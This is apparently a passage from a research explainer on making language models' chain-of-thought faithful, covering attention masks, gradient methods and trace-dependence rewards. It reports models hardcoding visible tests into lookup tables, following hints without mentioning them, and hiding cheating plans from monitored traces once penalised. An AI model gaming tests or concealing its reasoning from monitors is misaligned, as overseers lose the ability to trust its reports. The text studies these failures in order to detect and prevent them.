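**Update mask.** When the training program recomputes a rollout's probabilities, it blocks attention from the answer's tokens to the prompt's tokens, so the model has to predict the answer without attending directly to the question. But the model could attend to the question when it generated the rollout, so the program samples from one set of probabilities and updates another, as it does when a grammar is used during training.

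A **gradient mask** leaves the probability calculation unchanged but blocks the learning signal along the same links. The model can still use the direct route, but the update doesn't directly reinforce it.

**CoT Gradient.** The model's computation stays the same, but only the processing at the trace's tokens can change its weights. The answer still affects the update, because training backpropagates from the answer's probability to the values computed at those tokens.

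**FACT** slightly shifts the model's internal values for the prompt in the direction that most increases the training loss, then updates the model on the shifted values. This makes features of the prompt less reliable, so the model should come to rely more on the trace.

All four rely on a format that marks which tokens belong to the trace and which to the answer.

None of these methods guarantees that the answer depends on the words of the trace. After training, the model can attend to the question again. Even with the update mask in place, information about the question can get through, because the network computes the internal values at the trace's tokens while attending to the question. The model can use those values when it generates the answer, so in principle even a trace of filler dots could carry the question past the mask. Viteri and colleagues' method prevents this by passing the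 trace to the answer stage as plain text.

### What the masks and gradients changed

Jia and colleagues first trained Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, on arithmetic problems. Each prompt contained a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer, and the guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong hints, but its traces rarely mentioned the number in the hint. With each of the four methods, the traces mentioned it much more often. CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy on problems with wrong hints.

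A model could learn to mention the hint without using the mention. The researchers therefore changed the hint's value, once in the prompt and once in the trace, and measured how far each change moved the probabilities for the answer. They combined the two measurements into one score:

score = (effect of the trace − effect of the prompt) ÷ (effect of the trace + effect of the prompt)

The score ranges from −1, when only the prompt matters, to +1, when only the trace does. If changing the trace had an effect of 0.3 and changing the prompt an effect of 0.1, the score would be +0.5. The score became more negative during training under ordinary GRPO, but stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and both masks. FACT also did better than ordinary GRPO, but less consistently. These results are stronger evidence than the mentions because they come from altering the trace.

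The second task was to repair faulty programs. The prompt included some tests, and the reward depended only on passing them. The model could earn the reward with a lookup table that stored the expected output for each test, much as a hard-coded Prolog program stores its answer. The example prompt that Jia and colleagues print explicitly forbids this.

Gemma3-4B learned to hardcode the visible tests anyway under every method. It passed nearly all of them but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Under ordinary GRPO, the traces described general debugging and almost never included the lookup table. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the table often appeared in the trace too. The gradient mask failed here, though it had helped with the arithmetic. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern.

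A reader of the trace could therefore catch the cheating, but the trace still contained no repair of the program. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can expose a shortcut without removing it.

A third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to new situations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. CoT Gradient matched ordinary GRPO on accuracy, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. When the model trained with CoT Gradient followed a hint, the hint appeared in its trace about 90% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, that share fell during training.

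The two attention masks needed too many computing resources for this experiment, in which responses could have up to 10,000 tokens. The masks don't work with FlashAttention, the software that makes attention practical on long texts, and their overhead grows with the square of the text's length. CoT Gradient and FACT avoid this problem.

Jia and colleagues also measured the answer's dependence on the trace without using hints. They calculated how sensitive the answer's probability was to small changes at each token, then what share of the total sensitivity came from the prompt and what share from the trace. On the whole, their methods shifted sensitivity from the prompt to the trace.

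To check the measure, they compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%, as judged by four models. The sensitivity measure also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but a measure based on blocking the answer's access to the trace ranked it lower.

Jia and colleagues treat that reversal as an error in the second measure, but it may not be one. Acknowledging a hint and using the trace are different properties, and a model can rely heavily on a trace that leaves out the hint, as the loan model did when its verdicts followed its own remarks about income. A comparison of only two models can't settle which measure is better. Sensitivity to tiny changes also only roughly predicts what would happen if someone rewrote a whole step.

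### Rewarding dependence itself

Yu and colleagues took the more obvious course of adding one of their scores to the reward, either CIR (the effect of cutting the trace short) or SR (whether the trace is clear without the question):

R = answer reward + α × SR
R = answer reward + β × CIR

Weights of 1 worked best among those they tried. To save computation, they cut each trace at every tenth of its length instead of at every token. Rewarding either score raised it and generally raised the other too. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. The traces also contained more task-specific intermediate steps.

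The improvement in CIR is the more convincing result because CIR was not rewarded. A model might find a trick that raises SR, the rewarded score, without raising CIR.

The gains also persisted under the stricter version of SR, which removes paraphrases of the question, so the models had not simply learned to repeat the question in their traces.

Another weakness is that SR deletes only exact copies of the answer. If a trace contains "thirty-three", the second model could still read the answer there after the software deletes "33". Yu and colleagues don't report traces like this, but the formula would reward them.

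CIR is higher the later the answer becomes probable. In a trace of 100 tokens, if the answer's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, CIR is about 0.26 when the jump comes at token 50 and about 0.53 when it comes at token 100. A model could therefore raise its reward by adding padding before the decisive step, or by getting worse at answering early, since the reward doesn't depend on early answers being right.

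Summing the rewards has the same problem as adding a format reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rollouts' rewards differ only in the added score, so with SR the model learns to write clear traces that lead to wrong answers. On tasks that the starting model almost never solved, Yu and colleagues found that the added rewards made traces more specific but didn't reliably improve accuracy. Giving the extra reward only for right answers would remove this effect.

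### Teaching by example first

Yu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning instead of changing the reward. They chose eight ReasoningGym tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, including futoshiki, small sudokus and rotating a grid. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote traces that explained each solution as if to a student. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these traces without the final answers, then ran GRPO with the usual answer reward.

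| Expert traces | CIR after GRPO | SR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two examples made a difference. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without examples to roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. The model evidently could not find a good method by itself, or found one too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it. After training on 64 examples, its traces for the grid task showed the grid after each operation instead of only listing the operations.

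The examples gave the model traces that worked, which the answer reward could then reinforce. This also explains why the scores kept rising during GRPO, after the model had learned from the examples.

This method doesn't keep the answer dependent on the trace, though. If the network later learns to solve a task internally, the answer reward no longer favours the written steps. In the maze experiments, GRPO made one model's logs less valid even though the model had learned from half a million correct ones. A developer also needs a source of good traces for every kind of task. Even with good traces, a model that imitates an expert's explanations may learn what they should look like before it learns to use them.

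### Rewarding a judge's opinion

A judge model can check whether the whole trace supports the answer. CRAFT (2026), a method for answering questions that draw on several documents, trains with GRPO and combines rule-based rewards for structure with a judge model's reward for faithfulness. Such a judge could reject the trace "15 − 6 = 9, 9 + 8 = 17" when the answer is 33.

A judge that sees only the text can't determine whether the model used the trace to reach its answer, so the reward favours traces that are consistent with their answers, whether or not the model used them. A rise in the judge's score after training is weak evidence that the answers depend on the traces, because training optimised for that score. A better test would be to cut or alter the traces and check whether the answers change.

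According to Jia and colleagues, the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards traces that help a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. In the loan experiment, a trace about income would wrongly lead the second model to expect the same verdict for a Canadian and an American with the same finances. A trace that named nationality would let it predict the reversal. This method gives the judge more information and ties the reward to what the first model does, but it requires running that model on extra questions.

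### The objection to grading the trace

When the reward depends on what a trace contains, the model learns to write what the grader rewards, which may make it more honest or only make it sound honest. The worst case is a model that keeps behaving badly but stops writing about it, because people who check the trace for warning signs will then find it reassuring.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) showed this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, where a model kept cheating at programming tasks after a penalty had removed the plan from its traces. They advised developers of advanced models not to put strong training pressure on the trace. OpenAI still takes this advice seriously, and states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement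 learning.

In the programming experiment, the two parts of the reward conflicted because the answer reward encouraged cheating while the other part penalized the model for writing about it. The model could satisfy both by cheating without writing about it. The rewards for CIR, SR and faithfulness don't penalize mentioning any particular act, so they conflict less directly with the answer reward.

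The objection applies most strongly to a judge, because a model can learn to satisfy the judge's preferences, such as for orderly steps or a confident tone. It also applies to SR, where a second model reads the trace, though only to reach an answer. Because CIR uses no reader, it can't teach a model to please one, but it would also reward a private code as much as plain English, as long as the answer depended on it.

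Jia and colleagues point out that their methods change the update rather than the reward, so training needs no judge or monitor to grade the wording. This avoids the most direct form of the objection, but they warn that models might still learn kinds of concealment that the paper's tests don't cover.

If a developer wants to grade traces anyway, it helps to keep one measure out of the reward, because rewarding every available measure leaves no independent evidence. If the reward includes SR, for example, CIR and tests that alter the trace can serve as a check.

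### Whether a syntax checker raises the same concern

A checker that only looks for tags raises very little of this concern. It gives the same reward whether or not the trace mentions that the model followed a hint, so it doesn't reward concealment, though the trace can still be empty or decorative.

A stricter syntax can unintentionally penalize content. Suppose a bank requires the loan model to choose its reason from a fixed list: income, expenses, employment or education. A trace that honestly gave nationality as the reason would be malformed. If the other rollouts in its group were well-formed and all the verdicts were right, GRPO would heavily penalize the only honest trace, as it does any rare format failure, even though the checker never assessed honesty. A grammar with the same list would stop the model from writing that reason at all.

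Scores for structure are somewhere in between. The Prolog script that counts facts and equations doesn't interpret them, but the developers chose to count them because they wanted to see calculations. A model can satisfy the grader without reasoning by writing facts it never uses. A program can also gradually come to enforce the developers' taste, while remaining purely syntactic, if they read the traces, dislike what they find, and tighten the pattern after each round of training.

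The safest syntax reward therefore checks only where the trace begins and ends. If an application needs fixed fields, the schema can include a free-text field so that the model can give a reason the schema's designers did not expect and still pass the check.
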